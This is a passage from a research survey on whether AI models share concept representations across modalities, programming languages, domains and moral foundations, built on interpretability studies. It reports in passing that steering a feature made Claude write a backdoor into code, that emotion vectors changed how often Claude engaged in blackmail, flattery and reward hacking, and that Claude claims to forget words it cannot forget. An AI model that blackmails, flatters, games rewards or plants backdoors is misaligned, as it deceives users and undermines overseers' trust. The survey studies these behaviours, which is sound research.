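A small follow-up by Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, which they describe as work in progress, gives some idea of how often a language model's features respond to matching images. They applied a dictionary for the language model Gemma-2B to the image tokens of a version of LLaVA built on that model. They used 100 small photos from each of 100 classes, such as dolphins and skyscrapers. In the earliest layer, the most common feature in the dolphin photos was labelled as being about cooking recipes and server deployment. By layer 10, a feature for underwater animals fired on 88 of the 100 dolphin photos.

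At layer 12, 89 of the 100 cloud photos activated a feature labelled as cloud computing. A photo of the sky looks nothing like a data centre, so the connection almost certainly comes from the English word "cloud". Even if the label is wrong and the feature responds to every sense of "cloud", it would still be tied to the word. Captioning should produce links like this. A feature that fires on both a text and a picture therefore need not represent one meaning.

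Chen and colleagues also found that a simple classifier using these features could sort the photos almost as well as the image encoder. But thousands of arbitrary directions might also preserve enough information to tell a dolphin from a skyscraper, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues trained dictionaries on image encoders. They set a single feature in CLIP's encoder to a chosen value for every patch of a picture, and had LLaVA describe the result. This could insert a concept into LLaVA's answer or suppress it, without changing the language model. So a visual feature can predictably affect the text a model produces, although the experiment doesn't show whether the language model then represents the concept as it would after reading about it.

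### What an audio model represents before it answers

The most detailed evidence on sound comes from *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, August 2026), which studied Qwen3-Omni, an open model that answers questions about recordings. An audio encoder turns the recording into a series of tokens, which a 48-layer language model processes before it reaches the question. The researchers applied the logit lens to those audio tokens and checked how highly each of four possible answers ranked.

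The lens might favour some answers whatever the recording contains, simply because the words are common. To control for this, Fan and colleagues kept the question and the answers identical and changed only the waveform. They used the real clip, a different clip from the same category, or silence. For each of 140 clips, they took the answer that achieved the best rank anywhere in a band of layers. The table shows how often it was correct, adjusted so that guessing would give 25%:

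| Layers | Real clip | Different clip | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.0% | 31.8% | 38.0% |
| Middle | 40.0% | 32.2% | 21.8% |
| Late | 48.9% | 26.3% | 34.7% |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the middle layers, where silence does no better than guessing. They took the boundaries of those layers from earlier research on a "global workspace" in language models. But silence produces fewer audio tokens, which gives a word fewer chances to reach a high rank. Comparing the real clips with different clips avoids most of this problem, and the real clips scored 7.8 points higher in the middle layers and 22.6 points higher in the late ones. The sound clearly affects how the lens ranks the answers, but the evidence is weaker that its meaning is clearest in the middle layers.

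The correct answer usually isn't near the top of the list either. In the middle layers, its median rank was 2,297 out of 152,064 tokens with the real clip, 5,040 with a different clip and 26,241 with silence. The information appears at only 4% to 30% of the audio tokens in the clips examined.

In one case, the question was which president had been forced to resign. When Fan and colleagues asked the model to transcribe the recording, it produced almost nothing intelligible, and its caption mentioned only politicians in general. Yet the lens ranked "water", "gate", "scandal", "president" and "Nixon" first at various audio tokens. The model seems to have inferred these words from the recording rather than transcribed them. However, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the failed transcription doesn't prove that nobody on the recording said "Watergate".

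They also counted the languages of the top-ranked words in a larger set of 948 clips. The recordings and questions were in English, but only 52.6% of the top words were English, while 38.5% were Chinese and no other language had more than 4.3%. The Chinese word for "music" ranked first at some point in 30% of the music clips, compared with 6% of the others, which suggests the Chinese words were not just common tokens.

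These figures are hard to reconcile with the model converting its input into an English caption internally. They fit better with a concept that lies near words in both of the model's main languages, although a caption mixing English and Chinese would produce the same lens readings. This count had no swapped-waveform control, so the result of the waveform test doesn't apply to it.

A more direct test of captioning compared the model's answers from each recording with its answers from its own written caption of that recording. The model answered "lion" when given a roar but "wolf" when given only its caption of the roar. Over 1,000 clips, answers based on the audio were 7.6 percentage points more accurate overall and 11.1 points more accurate on non-speech sounds. For a sarcastic voice, the lens returned "frustration", which was in neither the caption nor the question. So the model doesn't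 reduce a recording to the caption it would write. But Fan and colleagues had asked for captions without emotion, so some of this information was bound to be missing. The model might still use an internal description in words that is much fuller than the written one.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the information the lens picks up. They chose ten clips for which the model answered correctly with the audio and incorrectly with the audio blanked out. Using a technique called activation patching, they copied the activations at the audio tokens from the run with audio into the run without it. This restored the correct answer in all ten cases when they copied the early layers, in nine with the middle layers and in none with the late layers. By the late layers, then, the model has already moved the information it needs out of the audio tokens. As in the translation experiments,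 patching can't show which part of the copied activations mattered.

Fan and colleagues call their study qualitative and acknowledge that the logit lens is cruder than newer methods, the main test set was small, and they picked the most vivid clips by hand. They also found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Omni, which has a different architecture but comes from the same family of models.

### Features that serve only images or only text

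Dual encoders should be the easiest place to find shared features, because their training rewards agreement between pictures and captions. But when Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained dictionaries on CLIP and three other vision–language models, almost all the features fired for just one of the two. For each feature, they calculated

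average strength on images / (average strength on images + average strength on text)

A shared feature would score about 0.5. Most scored close to 0 or 1, especially the features that fired most.

They also found that many of these features point in directions that barely distinguish images from text. This happens because a feature fires only when its value passes a threshold. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents "dog" and the second is 2 for images and −2 for text. A photo of a dog is then (1, 2) and the word "dog" is (1, −2). A feature with direction (1, 0.1) has a value of 1.2 on the photo and 0.8 on the word. With a threshold of 1, it fires only on the photo, although its direction is almost exactly the "dog" direction. Counting the features that fire on both would miss what the photo and the word have in common.

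This can't explain everything, because the directions can differ. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate dictionaries on images and captions and found the feature in each that best picked out a given kind of object. Across 65 kinds of object, the average cosine distance between the image feature and the text feature was 0.511 (a cosine similarity of about 0.49). Retraining alone can't account for the gap, because two dictionaries trained on the same type of data matched each other better than an image dictionary matched a text one.

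A similarity of 0.49 is far from both zero and identity. It is close to the 0.5 in the coloured-shapes example, where the "blue square" and "blue circle" directions share a blue component. The result could therefore reflect a common part plus a part specific to each medium, though an average similarity can't establish that structure.

Lee and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, a large enough dictionary gives each of two such directions its own feature, because that reproduces the activations most accurately. This split exaggerates the difference by turning two partly similar directions into entirely separate features.

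Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, started from the assumption that a shared concept should be equally strong, on average, in images and in text:

average of fₖ(image)² = average of fₖ(text)²

where fₖ is the strength of feature k. They added a small term to the training loss that rewards a dictionary for representing a picture and its caption in similar ways. On six dual encoders, the new dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones, with the share of variance they accounted for falling by 2.2 percentage points at most. But most of their features now fired on both images and text.

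Features that fired on both images and text represented things like colours, objects and actions, and accounted for nearly all of the match between pictures and captions. Single-modality features represented things like badly cropped photos or patterns in names. A few of them were very strong and acted almost as constant markers of "image" or "text". These features largely explain the modality gap, the tendency of images and captions to occupy separate regions of the space even when they match.

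When Dhimoïla and colleagues deleted the single-modality features, the two regions merged. Five of the six models remained almost as good at finding the right caption for a picture, and their recall (the proportion of correct matches found) fell by at most 0.021. In the smaller version of CLIP, recall fell by 0.125, so the features deleted from that model probably contained some shared meaning.

The researchers used artificial data, where they knew the right answer, to check whether a dictionary rewarded for finding shared features would find them even if they didn't exist. The extra term made no difference to how well the dictionary recovered the image and text versions of a concept when these had different directions, but when they had the same direction, the ordinary dictionary did much worse than the new one. This makes false sharing less of a worry, and the deletion test gives a reason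 to prefer the new dictionaries that doesn't depend on counting features. Still, all six models are dual encoders, and Dhimoïla and colleagues leave open whether models that generate text are organised in the same way.

There is some evidence of sharing in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) trained a single dictionary on the model's image and text tokens. Some features responded to both, but the responses to images were less precise. A feature for a park bench, for example, might also fire on the grass around it. At layer 15, the average score for how closely each feature keeps to one concept was 0.869 for text and 0.492 for images, although the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

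Liao and colleagues trained the dictionary to treat neighbouring, related patches as one region. This made the features cleaner on text as well as images, even though the rule applied only to image patches. At least some of the apparent fragmentation therefore came from the dictionary rather than the model.

### Whether separately trained models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a counterpart for images and text to the common-structure explanation for sharing across languages. They proposed that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a common model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

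Their evidence used nearest neighbours. Take a set of pictures with captions and choose one pair. An image model finds the ten pictures most similar to the chosen picture, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to the chosen caption. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the score is 0.3. In general, it is

number of neighbours in common / k

averaged over all pairs, where k is the number of neighbours each model looks for. On 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia, Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models agreed better with image models.

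Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more data. For one image model and one language model, the score with k = 10 was 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs, where chance would give about 0.01. It fell to 0.008 when neighbours could come from 15 million pairs. That is still far above chance for a set that large, but comparisons between two image models or between two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when the researchers enlarged their sets in the same way.

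The size of the set matters because a small one offers few close matches. With only a thousand pictures, both models may match a car with the only other car. With millions, the image model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the set, and the score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues kept that proportion as the set grew. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours, so the stable score reflects agreement about broad categories. They found the same pattern for video and sound, using sets of up to 100,000 items.

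On a standard set of labelled photos, more detailed captions improved agreement between language and image models only until the captions reached 100 to 250 words. Even then, agreement stayed below that between two image models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model represent fine detail but organise it differently. They also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend when their strength is measured by reasoning benchmarks, though the trend partly holds when it is measured by how well they predict text.

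This is good evidence against full convergence, but it doesn't rule out common concepts. Features for camera angle or writing style can determine the nearest neighbours even if both models have a clear direction for "car". The comparison is also weak evidence about a model trained on pictures and text together, since joint training can create links that separate training doesn't encourage.

### Abstract concepts

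Most of this evidence concerns things one can photograph or record. Lee and colleagues used kinds of object, Wu and colleagues used colours and animals, and the clearest audio cases were a lion, a train and a whip. Photos of lions look alike, so an image model could learn to group them from appearance alone, but it would need other information to group a fair trial with a fair division of a cake.

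Two features in Claude 3 Sonnet come closer to an abstract case. One fired on security flaws in code and on images of people getting around security measures. The other fired on discussions of software backdoors and on images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders and jewellery with a USB drive inside. A necklace and a line of code look nothing alike, so the second feature seems to respond to the concealed means of access they share rather than to a typical appearance. Templeton and colleagues also showed that forcing this feature to a high value made Claude write a backdoor into a program, but they report no test of whether changing the feature alters how Claude interprets an image. A caption such as "hidden camera", rather than the picture itself, could also have activated the feature.

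Consent would be even harder to identify in images, because a photo of a signature or a handshake shows a common sign of consent but not whether the person understood the terms or felt free to refuse. A feature that fires on such photos might represent only signing or shaking hands. Sound could offer a better test, because a willing "yes" and a reluctant one have the same transcript but can differ in tone. The "frustration" result gives some reason to think that an audio model could represent this difference.

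## Whether sharing extends across subject domains

Within one language, a model might use a single feature for mistakes in programs, sums and arguments, or a separate feature for each. It might also represent a discussion of security flaws differently from a program that contains one. But a feature that covers many subjects could be a topic detector, which responds to any text about, say, computers or travel, rather than a representation of a concept.

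### Errors in code

The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the most carefully tested cases, fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on typos in English prose. Templeton and colleagues used the same misspelling, "rihgt" for "right", in all four languages. In the programs, it was the name of one of two numbers to be added, and in the English text it appeared in the instruction "turn rihgt".

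So the feature doesn't respond to that string of letters wherever it appears, or to typos in general. It does respond to code errors other than typos, such as 1/0 and a function call to repeat a word −1 times. The texts that activated it also included programs that add a string to a number, write to a null pointer or assert that 1 equals 2.

The interventions support the same conclusion. When the researchers raised the feature on a correct program, the model invented an error message saying that Python could not add two integers, which is unrelated to spelling. The feature therefore seems to represent that something has gone wrong, while the rest of the model determines the kind of error. Lowering the feature made the model ignore the misspelling. When prompted for one more line of code, the model also rewrote the function with the correct spelling, although this result was sensitive to the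 details of the prompt.

The concept is general within a boundary, which can be described in two ways. The feature may cover only errors in code, or it may represent failures that a computer will report. The second description would explain why the feature does not activate on the English sentence, since a person can follow directions with a typo in them, whereas Python stops at an undefined name. A wrong step in a mathematical proof would be a better test than a typo because it is a serious mistake outside code. The interventions were also all on Python, so the evidence that the feature affects the output covers only one of the three languages. The feature may not be the model's only one for errors in code, as Templeton and colleagues suspect there are many.

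### Other programming languages

The code-error feature was unusual in how many programming languages it covered. Templeton and colleagues also examined features for syntax and other low-level parts of code, chosen mainly because they fired on Python. Some of these also fired on Java, a related language, but not on more distant ones such as Haskell. They expected more abstract features to cover more languages, but the code-error feature was the only concrete example they had found.

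More recent work has looked for a programming language with the central role that English may have among human languages. Earlier studies variously identified C#, Go and Python as that language. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) argues that two problems distorted some of these comparisons. The first is that all the activations point in roughly the same direction, so even randomly chosen pairs of programs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.74 at every layer in the three code models studied. The second is program length. In one model, the average length of a language's programs almost completely predicted how close that language seemed to English, with a correlation of up to 0.96 in magnitude.

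Diera and colleagues therefore subtracted the average activation and compared solutions to the same competition problems in 11 languages, using only programs of 200 to 800 characters. No language was central in all three models. Python and Ruby were consistently close, while C and C++ formed a strong pair in only two of the models. English descriptions of the problems were closest to Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain this, because Java had the most tokens in common with the descriptions but was among the languages furthest from them.

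Diera and colleagues also tested whether they could match a solution in one programming language to the solution of the same problem in another, out of 100 candidates. They first rotated both languages' activations into the space of a third. The score, the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct solution in the list, was about 0.2 whichever third language they used, compared with about 0.05 for random guessing. This suggests that the models' representations of whole programs have a modest amount in common across languages, mixed with a lot of other information. The study looked at similarity rather than features, and Diera and colleagues note that it has no causal test. They consider their results compatible with the semantic hub hypothesis, whose original paper also included tests on code and arithmetic.

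### Discussions and instances

Templeton and colleagues' security-flaw feature fired on text that only discussed such flaws and on programs that contained one without mentioning it. It also responded to some images. They had found it by looking for features whose activity helped to tell vulnerable programs from secure ones in a small set. This makes it less likely that the feature merely detects the subject of computer security, because a secure program can be just as much about security as a vulnerable one.

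When researchers increased the feature's activation while the model was writing a C program, the program allocated one byte too few for a string and never freed the memory. This experiment tested only code writing, so it doesn't show what the feature does when the model reads an article about security. The evidence that discussions of security flaws and actual instances of them share a feature is therefore mostly evidence about when the feature is active.

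An arithmetic feature is shared across domains that have even less vocabulary in common. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, as in 36 + 59. The same feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations. A citation doesn't mention addition, but the model may have to supply the year of publication, which it can work out by adding the volume number to the year before the journal's first volume.

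This feature covers only sums with those two final digits, but it covers them in texts on unrelated subjects. So how specific a concept is doesn't determine how many domains use it, and a feature that splits into narrower ones need not split by subject.

### Neighbouring features

Where one feature doesn't cover several subjects, related features may still have similar directions. Templeton and colleagues examined the features closest to an inner conflict feature. Features for balancing trade-offs were near those for opposing principles and legal conflict. Features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt were further from these, although the groups were not cleanly separated.

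The separation was clearer around a feature for immunology. Features for diseases, immune responses and vaccines lay in several connected groups, while features for legal and social immunity formed a group well apart from them. The medical and legal senses both involve protection from something, but the dictionary has separate features for them. They may appear in the same neighbourhood because they share this idea, or only because they share a word.

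The inner-conflict feature, whose typical examples include characters in a quandary, was also active in a very different setting. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. Claude normally says it has done so, which is impossible because the word is still in the conversation, and the feature was active just before this answer. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget it. The feature may represent a conflict between pleasing the user and telling the truth. However, the result is weak evidence that conflict in particular mattered, because increasing the activation of a different feature, for openness and honesty, also made Claude answer truthfully.

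### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotions are a good test of generality because they occur in almost every subject, often without being named. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from "happy" to "desperate", using probe directions rather than a dictionary of features.

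For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character experienced it. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for emotion e was then

vₑ = average over stories about e − average over all the emotions

Because every emotion had stories on the same 100 topics, the subtraction should remove most of the topic's influence. The vectors still contained some information unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues found the main directions in which activations on emotionally neutral texts varied, and removed these directions from the vectors.

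The subtraction also removes anything that all 171 emotions have in common, so the vectors can't show whether the model has a general concept of emotion. Vectors for medical, sexual and contractual consent built in the same way couldn't show whether consent has a common core, because the subtraction would remove it.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested the vectors on other kinds of text. In a large collection of documents and conversations, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. The researchers also wrote 12 messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning, and the matching vectors were generally active. The "loving" vector was active on all 12, perhaps because Claude tends to answer such messages with sympathy.

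In the most convincing of these tests, a user reported taking some amount of Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers varied the dose from safe to dangerous while keeping the subject and the rest of the wording the same. The activity of the emotion vectors changed with the dose, which should not happen if they responded only to emotional vocabulary or to medical topics.

To see whether the vectors affect Claude's choices, the researchers gave it pairs of activities from a list of 64 and had it choose one from each pair. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile"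 vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

They then added one emotion vector at a time to the activations on half of the activities and repeated the choices. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the effect of adding a vector closely followed its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

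This is strong evidence that the vectors influence choices between very different activities, but weaker evidence that Claude uses 35 distinct concepts to make them. A single direction running from good to bad, present to different degrees in every vector, could produce much the same pattern. The Tylenol test and the 12 messages are better evidence for specific emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors affect how often Claude engages in blackmail, flattery and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly). They call these effects functional emotions and say the effects do not imply any subjective experience.

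### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looked in the same model for concepts that many different computations can use. It introduced the Jacobian lens, which matches each word in the vocabulary with a pattern of activity. According to Anthropic, this pattern makes Claude more likely to use the word at some point.

The logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last, can fail because later layers may change how a concept is represented. Suppose a middle layer represents "France" along (1, 0), and later layers move it to (0, 1), the direction that the final matrix decodes as "France". The logit lens applies that matrix directly to (1, 0) and may produce an unrelated word. The Jacobian lens first estimates what the later layers usually do to (1, 0), then applies the matrix to the result.

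A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. If h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ on token t, and h(final, t′) is the last activation on the same or a later token t′, the lens uses

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over 1,000 prompts and all such pairs of tokens. It multiplies the middle-layer activation by J(ℓ) and then applies the model's usual final step. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that are peculiar to one context, and what remains is the tendency of an activation to make the model say certain words in general.

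The method also gives a direction for every word, which researchers can use to edit the model's activations. To replace France with China, they measure how much of each direction an activation contains and swap the two amounts. An activation with 3 units of "France" and none of "China" ends up with none of "France" and 3 of "China". Everything outside those two directions stays the same.

### One representation for several questions

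Gurnee and colleagues made this exchange in prompts that asked for the capital of France, its main language and its continent. The same edit changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. So the later parts of the model that produce these answers must all be able to use the "France" direction, directly or indirectly.

They repeated the test with four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, asking four questions for each group, for a total of 192 trials. The expected answer became the model's first choice in 76 trials (40%). Doubling the edit's strength raised this to 101 trials (53%). *J-Space* (2026), an explainer with a small reproduction on an open model, fairly interprets this as evidence of reuse but not of perfect control. Countries worked best and number words worst. The edit tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the activation, which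 may mean that the model represents small numbers along other directions or handles them in some other way.

The direction can also affect Claude's answer when the word never appears. Claude answered 8 when asked how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, but 6 after the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this, such replacements produced the expected answer 70% of the time.

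The model doesn't use these directions for everything, though. Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations on the question:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Writes Spanish | Writes Spanish |
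| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these kinds of task, but replacing it changed only the first three answers. The pattern was much the same across eight passages. Claude must have another way to represent the language when it continues a text. Several questions can therefore rely on the same concept while other tasks on the same passage rely on something else, and the feature's activity won't show which tasks rely on it.

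### What lies outside the workspace

The researchers use the term "workspace" for the concepts that the lens detects in the model. The term comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. At a typical middle layer, about 25 of the lens's directions are active, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. *J-Space* explains that this isn't the same as 10% of the model's dimensions or of its information. Much of the remaining variance seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping.

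Gurnee and colleagues split general concept vectors into a part inside the workspace, with 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it. They then asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to change its choice using each part at equal strength. The inside part, though much smaller, put the new concept among Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. In the middle layers, the next MLP also amplifies directions inside the workspace up to about ten times as strongly as random ones.

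Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, was broadly convinced. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's invitation, he describes reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. But the results on poetry and arithmetic did not replicate, possibly because of mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with an unstated middle step, replacing the answer always worked better than replacing the middle step.

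That last result bears on what a "France" direction represents. Nanda suggests that the model may have a general direction for Frenchness, which gives Paris when combined with "is a capital" and France when combined with "is a country". Replacing France would then partly replace Paris too. Gurnee and colleagues had tested for this in Claude, where replacing the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than replacing the answer, as expected if the model works out the middle step first. The difference matters less for reuse than for step-by-step reasoning, because a direction for Frenchness that combines with several questions would still be common to them.

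Other critics object to the comparison with consciousness. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel argues that a workspace theory reduced to what a system can report is scientifically trivial. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are much more favourable, but note that the model largely lacks the self-sustaining activity of a brain. They also doubt that 25 active directions mean 25 separate ideas, since several may be facets of one. None of this affects the France results, which do not depend on the theory.

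A more serious limitation for words with several senses is that the lens has exactly one direction per token. It would have one direction for "bank" whether or not the model treats a river bank and a savings bank as related. A single direction for "consent" would therefore not be evidence of a common core. The lens also has no single direction for "informed consent", which takes more than one token, although Gurnee and colleagues have begun to extend the lens to phrases.

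### Concepts and topic detectors

A feature that is active on a wide range of texts may represent either a concept or a topic. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for transport infrastructure that fired on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and raising its activation made Claude mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. Both results fit a feature that represents a way of getting across something, but they also fit one that represents travel as a subject. The same doubt applies to their general harm feature, which is active on texts about drugs, theft and violence.

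A better test keeps the topic fixed and changes whether the concept applies. Another of Templeton and colleagues' features responds to functions that add. It fired on the name of a function called "bar" when bar returned x + y, but not when bar returned x * y. It also fired when bar contained no plus sign but called another function that added, but not when that other function multiplied. The adding and multiplying versions are short arithmetic programs with nearly the same tokens, so a topic detector should respond to both.

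The intervention should also change the model's conclusion, not only the topic. When the researchers raised this feature's activation on a program that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude gave the result as 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. A feature for arithmetic in general would not be expected to shift the answer to 3. The France edit passes a similar test, because a general tendency to mention Chinese things would not produce Beijing for one question and Asia for another.

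A concept is common to several domains only if both results hold in each domain with the same feature. Few of these studies show that. The addition tests cover only code, and the code-error feature fired in three programming languages, but tests showed it changing the output in only one. The emotion vectors come closest. They respond to fiction, conversations and a change of dose, and they affect choices between unrelated activities, but those choices may depend on little more than whether an emotion is pleasant.

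## Whether moral concepts are shared across topics and languages

Betraying a friend, cheating in an exam and vandalising a grave have little in common except that most people think they are wrong. If a model represents all three partly in the same way, the common part could be a concept of wrongness, or something much simpler, such as a signal that marks any text about morality.

Most experiments on this question use moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others. According to this theory, people's moral judgements draw on several partly separate concerns. Care is about harm and suffering, fairness about cheating, loyalty about betraying one's group, authority about defying legitimate rules or leaders, and sanctity about degrading what people hold pure or sacred. Some versions add liberty, which is about oppression. A rival theory is that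 people judge all of these wrongs by how much harm they perceive. If a model represented morality in this second way, its activations might contain a single moral direction rather than five or six.

### Directions for six moral foundations

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for these directions in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. The data were sentence pairs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from handwritten examples. One sentence in each pair involved a moral foundation, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. Each of the six foundations, including liberty, had 40 pairs, 32 for training and 8 for testing.

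Reblitz-Richardson averaged the model's activations over the tokens in each sentence, then trained one probe per foundation at each layer to separate the moral sentences from the neutral ones. At a given layer, the six probe directions should have cosine similarities near 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral content, and near 0 if it represented the foundations as unrelated.

At layer 7 of 16, the average similarity over the 15 pairs of foundations was 0.26, ranging from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. Other layers gave similar averages, as did a larger OLMo model and one with a different architecture. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral directions in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average similarity was 0.013, although the probes were just as accurate. Reblitz-Richardson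 concludes that the model distinguishes the foundations but represents them with a common component, and that this component is specific to morality when compared with the six non-moral concepts.

Probes for unrelated concepts can look similar because they use the same neutral sentences. Suppose the directions for two unrelated concepts, a₁ and a₂, and for the neutral text, n, are all perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The probe directions are then roughly a₁ − n and a₂ − n, which have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain −n. When Reblitz-Richardson compared non-moral concepts with one common set of neutral sentences, the average similarity was 0.53. Giving every moral sentence its own neutral partner avoids most of this problem, so the method alone does not seem to produce the 0.26.

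### How large the common part is

The average cosine also determines how much of the directions lies along their main common direction. Take k vectors of length 1, in which every pair has a cosine similarity of c, and let s be their sum. The squared length of s contains k terms equal to 1 (each vector with itself) and k(k − 1) terms equal to c (each vector with every other), so

‖s‖² = k + k(k − 1)c = k[1 + (k − 1)c]

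The product of any one vector with s is 1 + (k − 1)c. The share of that vector's squared length that lies along s is therefore

(vᵢ · s)² / ‖s‖² = [1 + (k − 1)c]² / (k[1 + (k − 1)c]) = [1 + (k − 1)c] / k

For the five standard foundations (k = 5) and c = 0.26, the share is (1 + 4 × 0.26)/5 = 0.41, compared with 0.20 if the directions had nothing in common. The 0.41 figure applies to OLMo because its average cosine is still 0.26 when liberty is left out. With all six foundations, the formula gives 0.38, compared with 0.17 if the directions had nothing in common. The measured share in the layers with the most reliable directions was also 0.38. The real cosines are not all equal, but the formula still gives a minimum for the average share along s.

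It would be a mistake to read 0.41 as the size of a common moral concept. Suppose each direction is the sum of a common part and a private part, and the private parts are perpendicular to each other and to the common one. The cosine between two directions then comes entirely from the common part, which must account for 26% of each direction's squared length. The remaining 15% appears because s is built from the five directions and so includes some of each private part:

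0.41 = 0.26 + 0.74/5

With no common part, the second term alone gives the baseline of 0.20. As Reblitz-Richardson points out, the share is the average cosine written another way, so it adds no independent evidence.

### A moral concept or a moral topic

The probes learned to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, so the common part could be anything that moral sentences tend to have and neutral ones lack. It might represent wrongness, morality as a topic, conflict between people, or emotionally charged language. Reblitz-Richardson leaves the last possibility open. Testing it would take a set of emotional but non-moral concepts, each with matched neutral sentences.

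The non-moral set is also an easy comparison, because tense, formality and topic have no obvious reason to be similar, whereas loyalty and fairness belong to the same category. Six illnesses or six sports might have a positive average cosine too, because their directions would all include something about medicine or sport. The figure of 0.013 is good evidence that the method does not create a common part where none exists, but much weaker evidence that the moral common part is more than a shared topic.

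Another result suggests that part of it may come from the dataset. Reblitz-Richardson made a second set of directions for the larger OLMo model from 30 published moral scenarios, five for each foundation. For the same foundation, the old and new directions had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21. Within the original dataset, directions for *different* foundations had an average similarity of 0.41, calculated by the same method. With only five scenarios per foundation, noise would lower the similarity between datasets. Still, one would hope that the care direction from one dataset would be closer to the care direction from the other than to the loyalty direction from its own.

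There is better evidence that the directions carry over from simple sentences to dilemmas. One of the 300 dilemmas sets care against authority: a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. About 12% of a typical dilemma direction lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its two foundations, compared with 4% for two other foundations and 0.1% for a random direction. The gap between 12% and 4% suggests that the specific foundations matter. The 4% is still well above 0.1%, as would be expected if the foundations' directions had a part in common. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the rest of the dilemma direction represents the conflict itself, but it could also reflect the difference between a short story and a plain statement.

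Researchers could test for wrongness as they would for the feature that responds to functions that add, by changing only whether the concept applies. The nurse could give the same painkiller to the same suffering patient, once with the doctor's approval and once against the doctor's instructions. A direction for wrongness, unlike one for moral topics, should respond more to the second version, at least if the model classifies it as wrong. Changing the activation along that direction should also change how the model classifies theft and betrayal. Reblitz-Richardson ran some early interventions on individual foundations, but without the controls needed to rule out the general effect of disturbing the model.

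### Moral foundations in other models

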